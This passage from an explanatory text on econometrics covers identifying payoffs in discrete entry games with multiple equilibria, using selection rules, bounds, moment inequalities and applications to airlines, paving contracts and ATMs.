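If each firm gains from the other's presence, the outcomes to pool are "both enter" and "neither enters". Suppose both effects in the entry example were +0.5. A firm with u_i between −0.5 and 0 would enter only if its rival did, so if both values were in that range, both entering and neither entering would be equilibria. A firm would enter alone only when that was the unique equilibrium. Firm 1 would do so with probability (1 − d_2)/4, so if it entered alone 12.5% of the time, d_2 would have to be 0.5. de Paula describes a similar approach to timing decisions, such as when a husband and wife retire. In that model, only couples who retire together could have had more than one equilibrium.

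However, Jovanovic's *Observable Implications of Models with Multiple Equilibria* (1989) gives an example in which nobody ever acts alone. Suppose two friends each decide whether to install a messaging app that is useful only if both have it. Their costs of installing it are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and having the app in common is worth d to each of them, where 0 ≤ d < 1. Neither friend installing it is always an equilibrium. If both costs are at most d, which happens with probability d², both friends installing it is also an equilibrium.

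Pooling is useless here because "both or neither" has probability one whatever d is. Suppose that both friends install the app in 16% of pairs. Then d² must be at least 0.16, so d is at least 0.4. If friends both install the app whenever that is an equilibrium, d is 0.4. If they do so only a quarter of the time, d is 0.8. Any d from 0.4 to 1 fits the data if friends both install the app in a fraction 0.16/d² of the cases where that is an equilibrium. The observer therefore can't tell a very useful app that friends seldom adopt together from a less useful one that they always adopt when they can. De Paula reports that Bresnahan and Reiss showed that pooling has the same weakness in a wide class of games with discrete actions.

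### Making one player's choice certain

A researcher can also look for markets where one firm's decision is certain. Suppose some towns offer a tax rebate that only firm 2 can claim, which adds x_2 to its payoff from entering. If a rival's entry changes each firm's payoff by −0.5, firm 2 enters every town where x_2 is at least 1.5, because even with the lowest u_2 and a rival present it earns at least 1.5 − 1 − 0.5 = 0. Firm 1 always faces a rival in those towns, so it enters if u_1 + d_1 is at least 0, which has probability (1 + d_1)/2. If it enters 25% of those towns, d_1 is −0.5.

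Firm 2 now enters regardless of u_1, so firm 1's problem is that of a single decision-maker. The comparison in the first section wrongly put d_1 at −0.69 because firm 2's presence there depended on u_1. The method requires that the rebate have no direct effect on firm 1's payoff, since otherwise a large rebate would change both firms' decisions at once. Econometricians call this requirement an exclusion restriction.

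Tamer's 2003 paper uses this idea to prove a theorem about the two-firm game in which each firm's payoff also depends on observed characteristics. The unobserved terms must have a known distribution that doesn't depend on those characteristics. At least one firm must have a characteristic that affects its own payoff but not the other's, and that can take arbitrarily high and low values whatever the other characteristics are. No characteristic in a firm's payoff may be a linear combination of the others. Under these conditions, the data identify both interaction effects and the weight of every characteristic, with no assumption about selection. De Paula presents the theorem for effects of opposite signs, like those of the discounter and the department store. Where that game has no pure equilibrium, Tamer allows any outcome, so pooling the possible outcomes would include all of them and leave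 nothing to compare. *Identification and Estimation of a Discrete Game of Complete Information* (Bajari, Hong and Ryan, 2010) uses the same approach for discrete games more generally, with weaker assumptions about the form of the payoffs.

The theorem requires arbitrarily large values because the unobserved terms usually have no limit. If u_2 followed a standard normal distribution instead of a uniform one, no rebate would make firm 2's entry certain. Firm 2 would still stay out of up to 2.3% of towns with a rebate of 2.5, and up to 0.13% with a rebate of 3.5. If rebates (or surcharges, when x_2 is negative) also followed a standard normal distribution, only about 20 of 3,200 towns would have a rebate above 2.5, and on average fewer than one would have a rebate above 3.5. With 20 towns, the 95% confidence interval for d_1 would run from about −0.9 to −0.1.

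The estimate improves only slowly as the sample grows. The error of an ordinary estimate halves when the sample quadruples. Khan and Tamer (2010), in *Irregular Identification, Support Conditions, and Inverse Weight Estimation*, show that estimates can converge more slowly than this when identification depends on observations that are arbitrarily rare. In the rebate example, the researcher has to keep raising the cutoff as the sample grows to make firm 2's entry closer to certain, so the number of usable towns grows more slowly than the sample. Tamer's 2003 paper also contains an estimator for firms that hurt each other. It uses every market and converges at the ordinary rate. Tamer originally claimed that it was more precise than existing methods, but Jinyong Hahn found an error in the proof, and Tamer (2004), in *Corrigendum on Incomplete Bivariate Discrete Response Model with Multiple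 Equilibria*, concedes that the claim isn't true in general.

In real data, characteristics seldom make a decision certain, though some come close. In Ciliberto and Tamer's airline data, a longer route makes Southwest much less likely to fly it but has little effect on the older carriers. Long routes therefore show what those carriers earn without Southwest. With this method, measuring how much Southwest's presence costs them would also require routes that Southwest is almost sure to fly. De Paula notes that near-certainty is useful even when it doesn't determine payoffs exactly, because the identified set shrinks as one player's choice becomes more predictable.

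## Choosing a solution concept and a selection rule

When no characteristic of a market makes one firm's decision close to certain, researchers often add a selection rule to the model. The rule specifies which equilibrium the players reach when there are several, or how likely each one is. Every outcome then has a definite probability, so researchers can use maximum likelihood again. However, the estimated payoffs depend partly on the rule they choose.

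### Three rules for the entry example

In the entry example, (1 + d_1)(1 + d_2) = 0.25 under any rule that selects among pure equilibria, because both firms enter only when entry by both is the unique equilibrium. To find d_1 and d_2 separately, we need a second equation, which the share of markets where firm 1 enters alone (34.375%) can provide.

Suppose firm 1 always takes the market when either firm could be the sole entrant. It then enters alone whenever u_1 is above 0 and u_2 is below −d_2, which has probability 1/2 × (1 − d_2)/2. Setting this equal to 0.34375 gives d_2 = −0.375. The first equation then becomes (1 + d_1) × 0.625 = 0.25, so d_1 = −0.6. If firm 2 always takes those markets instead, swapping the firms in these steps gives d_1 = −0.375 and d_2 = −0.6.

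If a coin flip decides, firm 1 loses half of the multiplicity region, so

(1 − d_2)/4 − d_1 × d_2 / 8 = 0.34375

and the equation for firm 2 is the same with d_1 in the first term. Subtracting one from the other gives d_1 = d_2, and both effects are then −0.5.

| Who enters a contested market | d_1 | d_2 | Contested markets out of 3,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always firm 1 | −0.6 | −0.375 | 180 |
| Coin flip | −0.5 | −0.5 | 200 |
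| Always firm 2 | −0.375 | −0.6 | 180 |

All three rows reproduce the four observed frequencies exactly, so a test of fit can't distinguish between them. In the data, each firm enters alone equally often. If we assume firm 1 wins every contested market, then in this model competition must hurt firm 1 more to offset that advantage. A selection rule is therefore also an assumption about payoffs.

We can't estimate the rule from these data either. The share of markets with no entrant doesn't depend on d_1 or d_2, so only two independent frequencies remain to determine three unknowns: d_1, d_2, and the probability that firm 1 wins a contested market.

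### The rules researchers use

The simplest selection rule gives each equilibrium a fixed probability. In *Simultaneous Equations Models for Dummy Endogenous Variables* (1984), Paul Bjorn and Quang Vuong used a game to model how a husband and wife decide whether to take a job. The French version, *Modèles d'équations simultanées pour variables endogènes fictives* (1997), gives each equilibrium a weight of 1/2 when there are two, and each of the four outcomes a weight of 1/4 when there is no pure equilibrium. Bjorn and Vuong introduce weights to avoid imposing an arbitrary rule, and fix them at these values partly to simplify the estimation, but equal weights are arbitrary too.

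In their estimates for 2,020 American couples, a wife's job makes her husband less inclined to work, while a husband's job makes his wife more inclined to, which the paper calls puzzling. Because these effects have opposite signs, no couple has two equilibria at the estimated payoffs, and the weights of 1/2 play no part. The selection rule matters only through the weights of 1/4, which apply to couples who have only a mixed equilibrium. That equilibrium gives the four outcomes equal probability only if each spouse's indifference point happens to be 50%.

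Another approach is to assume an order of moves. Bjorn and Vuong (1985), in *Econometric Modeling of a Stackelberg Game*, let one spouse decide first and the other respond. In the entry example, letting firm 1 move first has the same effect as giving it every contested market. This assumption is reasonable if the researcher knows who moved first, but often nobody recorded the order. Kooreman (1994), in *Estimation of Econometric Models of Some Discrete Games*, used the same Dutch households to estimate simultaneous-move models, leader–follower models, and models in which couples never choose an outcome if both spouses prefer another.

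In *Estimation of a Model of Entry in the Airline Industry*, Berry (1992) considers up to 26 potential entrants per route and constructs an equilibrium by letting airlines enter in order of profitability until the next one would lose money. Other equilibria remain, because an airline left out may be able to replace the least profitable entrant. Assuming that airlines actually enter in this order rules them out. This assumption is justified if the firm with the most to gain moves fastest, but a less profitable firm may have entered years earlier. The rule also requires a profitability ranking that doesn't depend on which other firms enter. Berry ensures this by assuming that rivals affect profits only through their number, an assumption that fails for the motels in the last section.

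In the entry example, assigning each contested market to the firm with the higher u_i also gives effects of −0.5. This matches the coin flip because the data are symmetric. If the effects were −0.6 and −0.375, firm 1 would be the more profitable firm in 69% of contested markets.

When one player's action makes the same action more attractive to the others, as with the messaging app, the game has a best and a worst equilibrium, and the researcher can pick one of them. The researcher can find the equilibrium with the most adoption by starting with everyone adopting, removing those who would rather not adopt, and repeating until nobody else leaves. Starting with no adopters gives the equilibrium with the least adoption. Ackerberg and Gowrisankaran, who studied banks' adoption of an electronic payment system, allow each extreme to occur with some probability, as de Paula describes.

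Entry by rivals has the opposite structure, but with two firms, relabeling firm 2's actions so that staying out counts as "high" makes the firms' actions reinforce each other. One extreme equilibrium is then best for firm 1 and the other is best for firm 2. Jia (2008), in *What Happens When Wal-Mart Comes to Town*, uses an extreme equilibrium to estimate how chain stores affect other discount retailers. In our example, this would again mean giving every contested market to one chosen firm, with effects of −0.6 and −0.375. Relabeling generally fails with three mutual rivals because it cannot make all three pairs reinforce each other.

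Game theorists have proposed more general criteria. One equilibrium Pareto dominates another if every player is at least as well off in it and someone is better off. (Experimenters often say "payoff dominant" when everyone is better off.) Pareto dominance doesn't help with contested markets, because each firm prefers the equilibrium in which it is the one that enters. Risk dominance, which Harsanyi and Selten developed, favors the equilibrium where players lose more by deviating. With two players and two actions, this is the equilibrium with the larger product of the two players' losses from deviating alone.

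The two criteria can lead to quite different payoff estimates. Under Pareto dominance, the friends in the messaging-app example install the app whenever that is an equilibrium, which gave an estimate of 0.4 for d, the app's value to each of them. Under risk dominance, they install it only if their two costs add up to less than d. The probability of this is d²/2, which must equal the observed 16%, so d is about 0.57.

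### Which equilibria people reach in the laboratory

An experimenter sets the payoffs and can see which equilibrium people reach. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, put 107 students in seven groups of 14 to 16. In each of ten rounds, everyone privately chose a number from 1 to 7. Each person earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number in the group, minus 10 cents times their own number. Everyone choosing the same number, whatever it is, is an equilibrium. Each person earns $1.30 if all choose 7 and $0.70 if all choose 1, but a person who chooses 7 when someone else chooses 1 earns only $0.10.

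In the first round, 31% of the students chose 7. They learned the group's lowest number after each round, and by the tenth, 72% were choosing 1, which leads to the worst equilibrium for everyone. When students played in fixed pairs, most pairs reached 7, the best equilibrium. The payoff formula was the same in both cases, so a researcher who assumed the best equilibrium would have been mostly right about the pairs and wrong about the groups.

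In *Communication in Coordination Games*, Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross (1992) studied a game in which payoff dominance and risk dominance select different equilibria. One action earned a player 800 points whatever the partner did. The other earned 1,000 if the partner also chose it and 0 otherwise. A player maximizing expected points would choose the second action only if at least 80% sure that the partner would too, so the 800-point equilibrium is risk dominant. In the last 11 rounds, 97% of pairs played the 800-point equilibrium and none reached the 1,000-point one. When both players could first announce what they intended to do, most pairs reached the 1,000-point equilibrium.

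Battalio, Samuelson and Van Huyck (2001) kept the 80% threshold and varied how much players lost by choosing wrongly. Groups settled on the risk-dominant equilibrium more often when the loss was larger. Selection thus depends on group size, communication and the stakes, even when the set of equilibria stays the same. Researchers with market data can often observe the number of players, but seldom whether they communicated.

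In experiments on auction entry, Levin and Smith (2001) found more support for a mixed equilibrium than for the pure ones. Bajari and colleagues report Levin and Smith's explanation that a pure equilibrium would require the bidders to coordinate on who enters, and the number of possible groups of entrants grows quickly with the number of bidders.

### Estimating the selection rule with the payoffs

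If the payoffs are known, researchers can infer the selection rule from how often each outcome occurs. Bajari and colleagues consider a game in which two players each earn 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. There are two pure equilibria, (top, left) and (bottom, right), and a mixed one in which all four outcomes are equally likely. Suppose the players end up at (top, left) 50% of the time, at (bottom, right) 30% and at each mismatch 10%. Mismatches come only from the mixed equilibrium, so it must account for 40% of plays. It also produces each matched outcome in 10% of plays, which leaves 40% for the (top, left) equilibrium and 20% for (bottom, right).

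In field data the payoffs are unknown too, and Bajari and colleagues estimate them together with the selection rule. They list features that might make an equilibrium more likely, such as being pure or maximizing the players' total payoff. Each feature gets a weight, and the probability of an equilibrium is proportional to the exponential of its total weight. They compute every equilibrium for many simulated payoffs and search for the payoffs and weights that best match the observed outcomes.

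Bajari and colleagues apply this to bids for 414 highway paving contracts in California in 1999 and 2000, treating entry by the four largest contractors as a game. They estimate that an equilibrium that maximizes joint profits is more than 600 times as likely as an otherwise identical one that doesn't, and that a Pareto-dominated equilibrium is about 200 times less likely than one that differs only in not being dominated. They interpret this as a sign of tacit collusion. They also conclude that mixed equilibria are more likely than pure ones, but the 95% interval for the weight on mixed equilibria includes zero.

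In this application, the researchers first used the bids to estimate what each contractor would expect to earn against each set of rivals, which most entry studies cannot do. Only the costs of preparing a bid and the selection weights then remained to be estimated from entry decisions.

Their proof of identification needs strong conditions when the researcher observes only entry decisions. To recover the payoffs, the researcher needs characteristics that take extreme values, as in Tamer's theorem. Selection must depend only on the payoffs, and multiplying all payoffs by the same number must not affect it. The researcher can then study selection in games where the observed characteristics are so large that the unobserved terms hardly matter, and apply the result to ordinary games. The number of equilibria must also be smaller than the number of outcomes. This always holds in games with two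 players and two actions each, which have four outcomes and at most three equilibria (apart from ties), but it generally fails in larger games.

Their alternative approach uses characteristics that affect one player's payoff but not the others' payoffs or the selection rule, such as a contractor's distance from the site. Selection must depend on the payoffs only through a few summary numbers, so that the data supply more equations than unknowns. As de Paula points out, having enough equations is necessary but not sufficient for identification, and an error in the form of the selection rule is likely to distort the payoff estimates too.

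Learning algorithms also impose a less visible selection rule, because the way they search determines which equilibrium they reach. Even a correctly estimated rule may stop applying when a policy changes the game.

### Assuming less than Nash equilibrium

The choice of solution concept comes before the choice of selection rule, and it also affects the inferred payoffs. Pure Nash equilibrium, for example, rules out the case where two firms simultaneously decide whether to enter a contested market, each expects the other to stay out, and both enter.

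A player first discards any action that is worse than another whatever the others do, then any action that is worse than another once the others' discarded actions are ruled out, and so on. The actions that remain are called rationalizable. In the entry example, rationalizability gives the same prediction as before in every market outside the multiplicity region, but inside it both firms may enter, or one, or neither.

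Aradillas-Lopez and Tamer (2008) studied how much identifying power researchers lose when they assume rationalizability instead of equilibrium, and the entry example shows that the loss can be large. Suppose the firms are identical and both effects are −0.75 rather than −0.5. The multiplicity region now contains 450 of the 3,200 markets. If both firms enter 150 of these by mistake and each firm enters another 150 alone, the totals are 200 markets with both firms and 1,100 with each firm alone, as observed. Any effect of −0.5 or stronger can fit the data in this way, so rationalizability gives an upper bound of −0.5 on d and no lower bound, whereas pure Nash equilibrium gave exactly −0.5.

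A wrong solution concept can also lead to bad policy. *Discerning Solution Concepts* (Kashaev and Salcedo, 2019) shows this with two firms that may or may not be cautious. Cautious firms stay out of contested markets for fear that the other will enter. Suppose that a firm entering a market pays a cost, equally likely to take any value from −7 to 7, and earns a bonus if it is alone there. (A negative cost means that the firm gains even against a rival.) If the firms are cautious and the bonus is 4, then of 196 markets, on average 49 have both firms, 61 have each firm alone and 25 have none. Firms that play pure Nash equilibria with a bonus of 2, and split the contested markets evenly, produce the same averages.

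Now the government offers firm 1 a subsidy of 1 for entering a market that firm 2 does not enter. Under the Nash model, the number of unserved markets falls from 25 to 20. If the firms are in fact cautious, it rises to 26. The subsidy then brings firm 1 into three markets that nobody served, but it also makes firm 1 a possible entrant in four markets where only firm 2 could enter before, and firm 2 stays out of those four, leaving them unserved.

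Kashaev and Salcedo also prove that richer data can remove this ambiguity. Each firm needs a characteristic like the one in Tamer's theorem, such as its distance from its headquarters. These characteristics must affect behavior only through the payoffs, the unobserved terms must be normally distributed or satisfy a weaker condition, and the firms must play rationalizable actions. The data then determine the payoffs and how the firms behave at each combination of payoffs, including inside the multiplicity region, where cautious firms would behave noticeably differently. If the characteristics could also affect behavior directly, researchers couldn't tell Nash play from other rationalizable play even if they knew the payoffs exactly.

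*An ordinal approach to the empirical analysis of games* (Lazzati, Quah and Shirai, 2023) tests for pure Nash equilibrium without a selection rule or a formula for payoffs. It assumes only that each firm is more inclined to enter when its own conditions improve and less inclined when its rival enters. So if firm 2's conditions improve, the share of markets with both firms can't fall. The full test lists every way a market could respond to changes in conditions, removes the responses that would violate the assumptions, and checks whether some mixture of the rest reproduces the data. If none does, that is evidence against the model. Passing the test shows only that pure Nash play could have generated the data.

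### Assuming less about information

Researchers can also assume less about what the players know. In a Bayes correlated equilibrium, a hypothetical mediator sees the circumstances and privately recommends an action to each player. Each player must want to follow the recommendation given what they know. Bergemann and Morris showed that these recommendations reproduce every equilibrium that could arise if the players had more information than the researcher assumes. Magnolfi and Roncoroni (2021) applied the concept to entry games.

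Suppose two firms each earn 3 in a market alone, lose 2 if both enter, and earn 0 by staying out. A mediator is equally likely to recommend that both enter, that only firm 1 enters, or that only firm 2 does. A firm told to enter thinks the other is equally likely to be in or out, so it expects to earn 0.5 and enters. A firm told to stay out knows that its rival is entering, so it obeys. Both firms therefore enter a third of the time, and in those cases each would regret entering.

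*Stable Outcomes and Information in Games* (Koh, 2021) argues that such regret is implausible in long-lived markets, where a firm can see its rivals and leave. In Koh's Bayes stable equilibrium, the mediator publicly announces all the recommended actions, and no player wants to deviate after hearing them. In the example, each firm would hear that the other was also entering and would stay out. Players also learn from what their rivals do. For example, the founder of Tully's Coffee described a strategy of opening across the street from every Starbucks because Starbucks was good at finding locations. The concept suits markets where firms can change their decisions cheaply, since otherwise a firm might stay only because leaving is expensive.

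For McDonald's and Burger King, the identified set under Bayes stable equilibrium has at most 5% of the volume of the set under Bayes correlated equilibrium, with the same assumptions about information. Koh measures volume by multiplying the lengths of the confidence intervals for all the parameters, which makes the difference look larger than it is for any single parameter. With ten parameters, shortening every interval by 26% would reduce the volume to 5% of its original value.

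Koh also compared assumptions about what the chains know. Under some assumptions common in earlier studies, no payoffs fit the data. With no assumption about what the chains know, the set of payoffs that fit was too large to be useful. The set was informative under an intermediate assumption, that McDonald's knows the unobserved part of its own payoff accurately and Burger King may know nothing about its own.

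## Bounding payoffs without a selection rule

A researcher can learn about payoffs without knowing how players choose among equilibria. An outcome must occur whenever it is the only equilibrium, and it can't occur when it isn't an equilibrium. Its frequency is therefore at least the probability that it is the only equilibrium and at most the probability that it is an equilibrium. The researcher can rule out any payoffs for which the observed frequency falls outside these bounds.

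### Bounds for the entry example

"Only firm 1 enters" is an equilibrium when u_1 is above 0 and u_2 is below −d_2, which has probability (1 − d_2)/4. It is the only equilibrium in those cases unless u_1 and u_2 fall in the multiplicity region, which has probability d_1 × d_2 / 4. Firm 1 entered alone in 34.375% of markets, so

(1 − d_2)/4 − d_1 × d_2 / 4 ≤ 0.34375 ≤ (1 − d_2)/4

The right-hand inequality requires d_2 to be −0.375 or lower. With a weaker effect, firm 2 would join firm 1 too often for firm 1 to have been alone in 1,100 markets. By the same reasoning, d_1 must be −0.375 or lower.

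Entry by both firms is never one of several equilibria, so its two bounds coincide and give (1 + d_1)(1 + d_2) = 0.25, as before. Since 1 + d_2 is at most 0.625, 1 + d_1 is at least 0.4. The identified set therefore contains every pair with d_1 between −0.6 and −0.375 and

d_2 = 0.25/(1 + d_1) − 1

The left-hand inequality rules out nothing more in this example. The effects −0.2 and −0.6875 fit the number of entrants but are now ruled out, because they would allow firm 2 to be alone in at most 960 markets, and it was alone in 1,100.

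Every rule for choosing between the two pure equilibria leads to one point in this set, even if the rule depends on u_1 and u_2 or differs from market to market. The three rules in the last section gave the set's two ends and its middle. At d_1 = −0.55 and d_2 = −0.44, firm 1 is the only possible sole entrant in 960 markets, so it must have been the sole entrant in 140 of the 196 markets where either firm could have been.

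The set implies that a rival's presence lowers each firm's payoff by at least 0.375 and that the average of the two effects lies between −0.5 and −0.4875. It does not determine which firm is hurt more. Reporting a separate range for each effect would lose the bound on the average, because the two ranges also allow both effects to be −0.6, in which case both firms would enter only 4% of markets, not 6.25%.

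### The procedure for larger games

In larger games, nobody can work out these probabilities by hand. Ciliberto and Tamer estimate them by simulation. They assume complete information, pure equilibria, and a known family of distributions for the unobserved parts of profits. They then proceed as follows:

1. Among markets with the same observed characteristics, count how often each outcome occurs. With six airlines there are 64 possible outcomes, one for each combination of airlines.
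2. Choose candidate payoffs, and draw many sets of unobserved terms for each market. Use the same random draws for every candidate.
3. For each draw, check which of the 64 outcomes are equilibria. If there is only one, add 1 to its lower count and 1 to its upper count. If there are several, add 1 to the upper count of each.
4. Divide the counts by the number of draws. This gives a lower and an upper bound on the probability of each outcome.
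5. Measure how far the observed frequencies lie outside the bounds, and repeat with other candidates.

In the two-firm example with effects of −0.5, 1,600 draws would on average include 500 in which "only firm 1 enters" is the unique equilibrium and 100 in which it is one of two equilibria. The bounds on the probability of this outcome would be 0.3125 and 0.375, and the observed frequency of 0.34375 lies between them.

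The measure in step 5 is a distance function. For each market, it squares the amounts by which the frequencies fall below their lower bounds, sums the squares, and takes the square root. It does the same for the amounts by which the frequencies exceed their upper bounds, adds the two results, and averages the totals over markets. For the rejected pair −0.2 and −0.6875, firm 2's frequency is 0.04375 above its upper bound and firm 1's is 0.04375 below its lower bound, so the distance is 0.0875. The distance is zero for every pair in the identified set.

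In a finite sample, even the true payoffs will usually have a distance above zero. Ciliberto and Tamer therefore keep every candidate whose distance, multiplied by the number of markets, is within a cutoff of the smallest such value. They obtain the cutoff by repeating the calculation on many subsamples of markets, following Chernozhukov, Hong and Tamer (2007). The resulting confidence region should contain the true payoffs with at least 95% probability. Because the region has many dimensions, they report only the lowest and highest value of each parameter in it. The underlying set may not be sharp, since the bounds treat each outcome separately.

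### Six airlines

Ciliberto and Tamer applied this procedure to 2,742 US markets in the second quarter of 2001. A market is a trip between two airports, in either direction and with or without a connection. They treated American, Delta, United and Southwest as separate players. They combined America West, Continental, Northwest and USAir into a "medium" type, and the small low-cost carriers into another. About 7% of the markets had no carrier, 31% had one, and 1% had all six.

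Two variables help separate an airline's own profitability from its response to rivals. Airport presence is the share of an airport's routes that the airline flies, averaged over the two ends of the trip. The cost variable is the extra distance a passenger would travel by connecting through the airline's nearest hub, relative to the nonstop distance. In the basic version, each variable affects only the profit of the airline it describes, so both serve as exclusion restrictions.

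The table compares two versions of the model. In one, every airline has the same effect on every rival, as in Berry's earlier model, and in the other, each airline has its own effect. The ranges come from 95% confidence regions. The effects are in units set by the spread of the unobserved terms, so their relative sizes matter more than their absolute values.

| | Equal effects | Effects differ by airline |
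|---|---|---|
| Effect on rivals: any airline | −14.2 to −10.6 | |
| American | | −10.9 to −8.8 |
| Delta | | −10.0 to −8.6 |
| United | | −10.1 to −4.9 |
| Medium airlines | | −11.5 to −9.4 |
| Small low-cost carriers | | −19.6 to −14.6 |
| Southwest | | −12.9 to −11.0 |
| Effect of own airport presence | 3.1 to 5.1 | 11.3 to 14.3 |
| Effect of market distance | 4.4 to 7.0 | 0.1 to 1.0 |
| Markets with equilibria that differ in the number of airlines | 0% | 52.3% |

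All the effects on rivals are negative. The ranges for American, Delta and United overlap, so the three can't be ranked from the data. In a richer version of the model, Delta's entry lowers the probability of seeing American in a market by as much as 33%, but lowers the probability of seeing a small low-cost carrier by only about 3%.

Assuming equal effects guarantees that all equilibria in a market have the same number of airlines, so the 0% follows from the assumption. When the effects can differ, about half of the markets could support different numbers of airlines, like the highway exit that could support either one low-quality motel or two high-quality ones. Pooling outcomes by the number of entrants would then rely on a number that the model doesn't determine in those markets.

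Assuming equal effects also changes the other estimates. The effect of market distance is then several times larger, and the two ranges don't overlap. Ciliberto and Tamer interpret this as bias from assuming symmetry. The version with separate effects has a smaller minimum distance (1,644 instead of 1,756). But in both versions, the observed outcome is among the predicted equilibria in only about 33% of markets.

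Some of these findings depend heavily on the specification. The share of markets with equilibria of different sizes is 65% if an airline's effect on rivals can also grow with its airport presence. It falls to 35% if the unobserved terms can also be correlated across airlines, which gives the best fit, and to 7% if the model omits airport presence. Ciliberto and Tamer tried omitting it because airlines choose where to build up their presence, so it may not be a fixed characteristic. In that version, the effect of the small low-cost carriers is between −11.5 and −8.9, no stronger than that of the others. The evidence that competitors lower an airline's profits is therefore much stronger than the evidence on which competitors lower them most.

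### Choices that must beat the alternatives

Ciliberto and Tamer's method needs a distribution for the unobserved terms and a way to find the equilibria. Pakes, Porter and colleagues (2014), in *Moment Inequalities and Their Application*, avoid both by using revealed preference, the principle that people's choices show what they prefer. In any Nash equilibrium, no player expects to gain by choosing differently, so the researcher needs no selection rule.

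Suppose we want to know what an ATM costs a bank to install and run, and we can work out the revenue from each machine. With invented numbers:

| | Revenue from the last ATM installed | Revenue one more ATM would have brought |
|---|---|---|
| Bank A | $30,000 | $22,000 |
| Bank B | $20,000 | $26,000 |
| Bank C | $28,000 | $24,000 |
| Average | $26,000 | $24,000 |

Bank A's choice implies a cost between $22,000 and $30,000. Bank B's last ATM earned less than the next one would have, so no cost can explain its choice if it knew these revenues in advance. But it had to decide before it knew them. If banks' forecasting errors cancel out on average, we can average the revenues across banks, which puts the cost between $24,000 and $26,000. Bounds like these, which compare averages that depend on the payoffs, are called moment inequalities. The bounds on outcome frequencies are moment inequalities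 too, because a frequency is an average of zeros and ones.

The researcher must be able to calculate what a player would have earned from an alternative action. The calculation must account for anything that would have changed as a result, such as the interest rates that banks set after seeing one another's ATM networks.

The method also depends on why the researcher's figures differ from what the players expected. Forecasting and measurement errors that players didn't know about when choosing cause no difficulty, because they average out. But a player may also have acted on information the researcher can't see. That information is related to the choice, so it doesn't average out over the players who made that choice.

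In the entry example, firm 1 must have preferred entering to staying out in the 200 markets that both firms entered, so u_1 + d_1 must be at least 0 on average in those markets. If we treated u_1 as an error with an average of zero there, we would wrongly conclude that d_1 is at least 0 and that competition doesn't hurt firm 1. Firm 1 enters against a rival only when u_1 is high enough to offset d_1. If d_1 is −0.5, u_1 averages 0.75 in those markets.

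Pakes and colleagues' application to ATMs, which builds on Joy Ishii's study of banking in Massachusetts, avoids this problem. Banks may know that their own ATMs cost more or less than average. But every bank could have installed one more machine, so an average over all banks includes high-cost and low-cost banks in their true proportions, and the cost differences cancel out. This gives a lower bound on the average cost.

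Removing a machine is different because 5.5% of the banks had none. Those banks probably had high costs, so leaving them out would make the upper bound too low. Pakes and colleagues correct for this by assuming that banks' cost differences are symmetric around zero and that banks know one another's costs.

For 291 banks in 10 markets in 2002, the average cost of an ATM was between $24,452 and $25,283 without the correction. With it, the upper bound rose to about $26,500, and the 95% confidence interval ran from $20,472 to $30,402. A standard method that treats the number of ATMs as continuous gave $28,528, well above the estimated range. Ordered probit, another standard method, doesn't allow for forecasting errors and couldn't be used on these data because some banks were in bank B's position.

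Canay, Illanes and Velez (2023), in *A User's Guide for Inference in Models Defined by Moment Inequalities*, assume a limit on the value of players' private knowledge. They estimate Coca-Cola's monthly cost of offering a product in one city before it bought the drinks company Energy Brands in 2007. If what the company knew and the researchers didn't was worth at most $500,000 per product and month, the 95% interval for the cost is $4,300 to $23,300. If the limit is $1 million, the interval is −$23,300 to $28,900, which doesn't rule out a cost of zero or less.

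The two approaches need different data. Entry studies usually have no figures for profits, so the researcher has to model the unobserved terms and assume that firms make no mistakes. Revealed-preference inequalities allow for mistakes and don't require the researcher to compute equilibria. But they work best when the researcher can estimate profits well enough to leave out little of what the firms knew.

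### What a confidence region should cover

When payoffs are only partially identified, a 95% confidence region can be designed to contain either the true payoffs or the whole identified set with 95% probability. A region designed for the whole set is usually larger, because it has to cover every point in the set, including the true payoffs.

If the 3,200 markets in the entry example are a sample, a confidence interval for the true d_1 runs from about −0.65 to −0.32, and one for the whole range of possible values runs from about −0.66 to −0.31. The second is wider because it has to allow for sampling error at both ends at once, while the true value can be close to only one end.

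As Canay and colleagues recount, Imbens and Manski argued that a confidence region should cover the true parameter value, rather than the whole identified set, because there is only one true value. Henry and Onatski described a decision problem where that aim is unsuitable. Most of the literature uses regions that cover the true value. Ciliberto and Tamer originally covered the whole set, but switched to covering the true value at the suggestion of their journal's co-editor.

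Researchers usually construct such a region by testing every candidate value and keeping the ones they can't reject. They reject a value if the data violate any inequality by more than chance would explain. The cutoff for rejection rises with the number of inequalities that could be violated by chance. With six airlines, each combination of market characteristics has 128 inequalities, two for each outcome. If all 128 held as equalities and were independent, the largest violation would exceed 3.35 standard errors in 5% of samples. With ten such inequalities, the cutoff would be 2.57.

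Many inequalities hold by such a wide margin that chance could hardly produce a violation. Counting them raises the cutoff and makes the region needlessly large, so Andrews and Soares (2010) proposed ignoring them. A common rule ignores an inequality if the data satisfy it by more than √(log n) standard errors, which is about 2.8 for 3,200 markets. Andrews and Barwick (2012), in *Inference for Parameters Defined by Moment Inequalities*, compared the available methods and recommended a way to choose the margin from the data, with a correction to the size of the test.

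### The cost of computation

Testing every candidate quickly becomes impractical as the number of parameters grows. Canay and colleagues used a grid of 1,401 values for each cost, which makes about 2 million combinations for two costs. The same grid for six parameters would have more than 10^18. Canay and colleagues consider computation the main obstacle to wider use of these methods. Researchers also use numerical optimizers instead of a grid, but these can stop before they reach the optimum. In one of Canay and colleagues' specifications, the same problem gave different intervals in Matlab, Python and R.

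Koh (2026), in *Estimating Discrete Games of Complete Information*, reports that a recent study by Ciliberto and Jäkel took about a week to compute. Koh's faster method uses only the upper bound on each outcome's probability. This bound is the probability that the outcome is an equilibrium, meaning that every firm's action is a best response to the others'. If the firms' unobserved terms are independent, the bound is the product of a separate probability for each firm. For "only firm 1 enters", it is the probability that firm 1 would enter an empty market times the probability that firm 2 would stay out of a market with firm 1 in it.

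If the unobserved terms also follow the logit distribution, a standard choice in models of individual decisions, each probability has a simple formula. The researcher no longer has to simulate draws or list equilibria. The set of payoffs that satisfy the inequalities is also convex (it has no dents or holes), so an optimizer can reliably find the lowest and highest value of each parameter. If firms in the same market share an unobserved advantage, such as strong local demand, the method repeats the calculation for a range of assumptions about how important that advantage is.

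*Moment Inequalities and Partial Identification in Industrial Organization* (Kline, Pakes and Tamer, 2021) calls the set obtained without the lower bounds an outer set, which need not be sharp. In the entry example, d_1 and d_2 still each lie between −0.6 and −0.375, but both could equal −0.375. The lower bounds rule that out because both firms would then have to enter at least 9.8% of markets.

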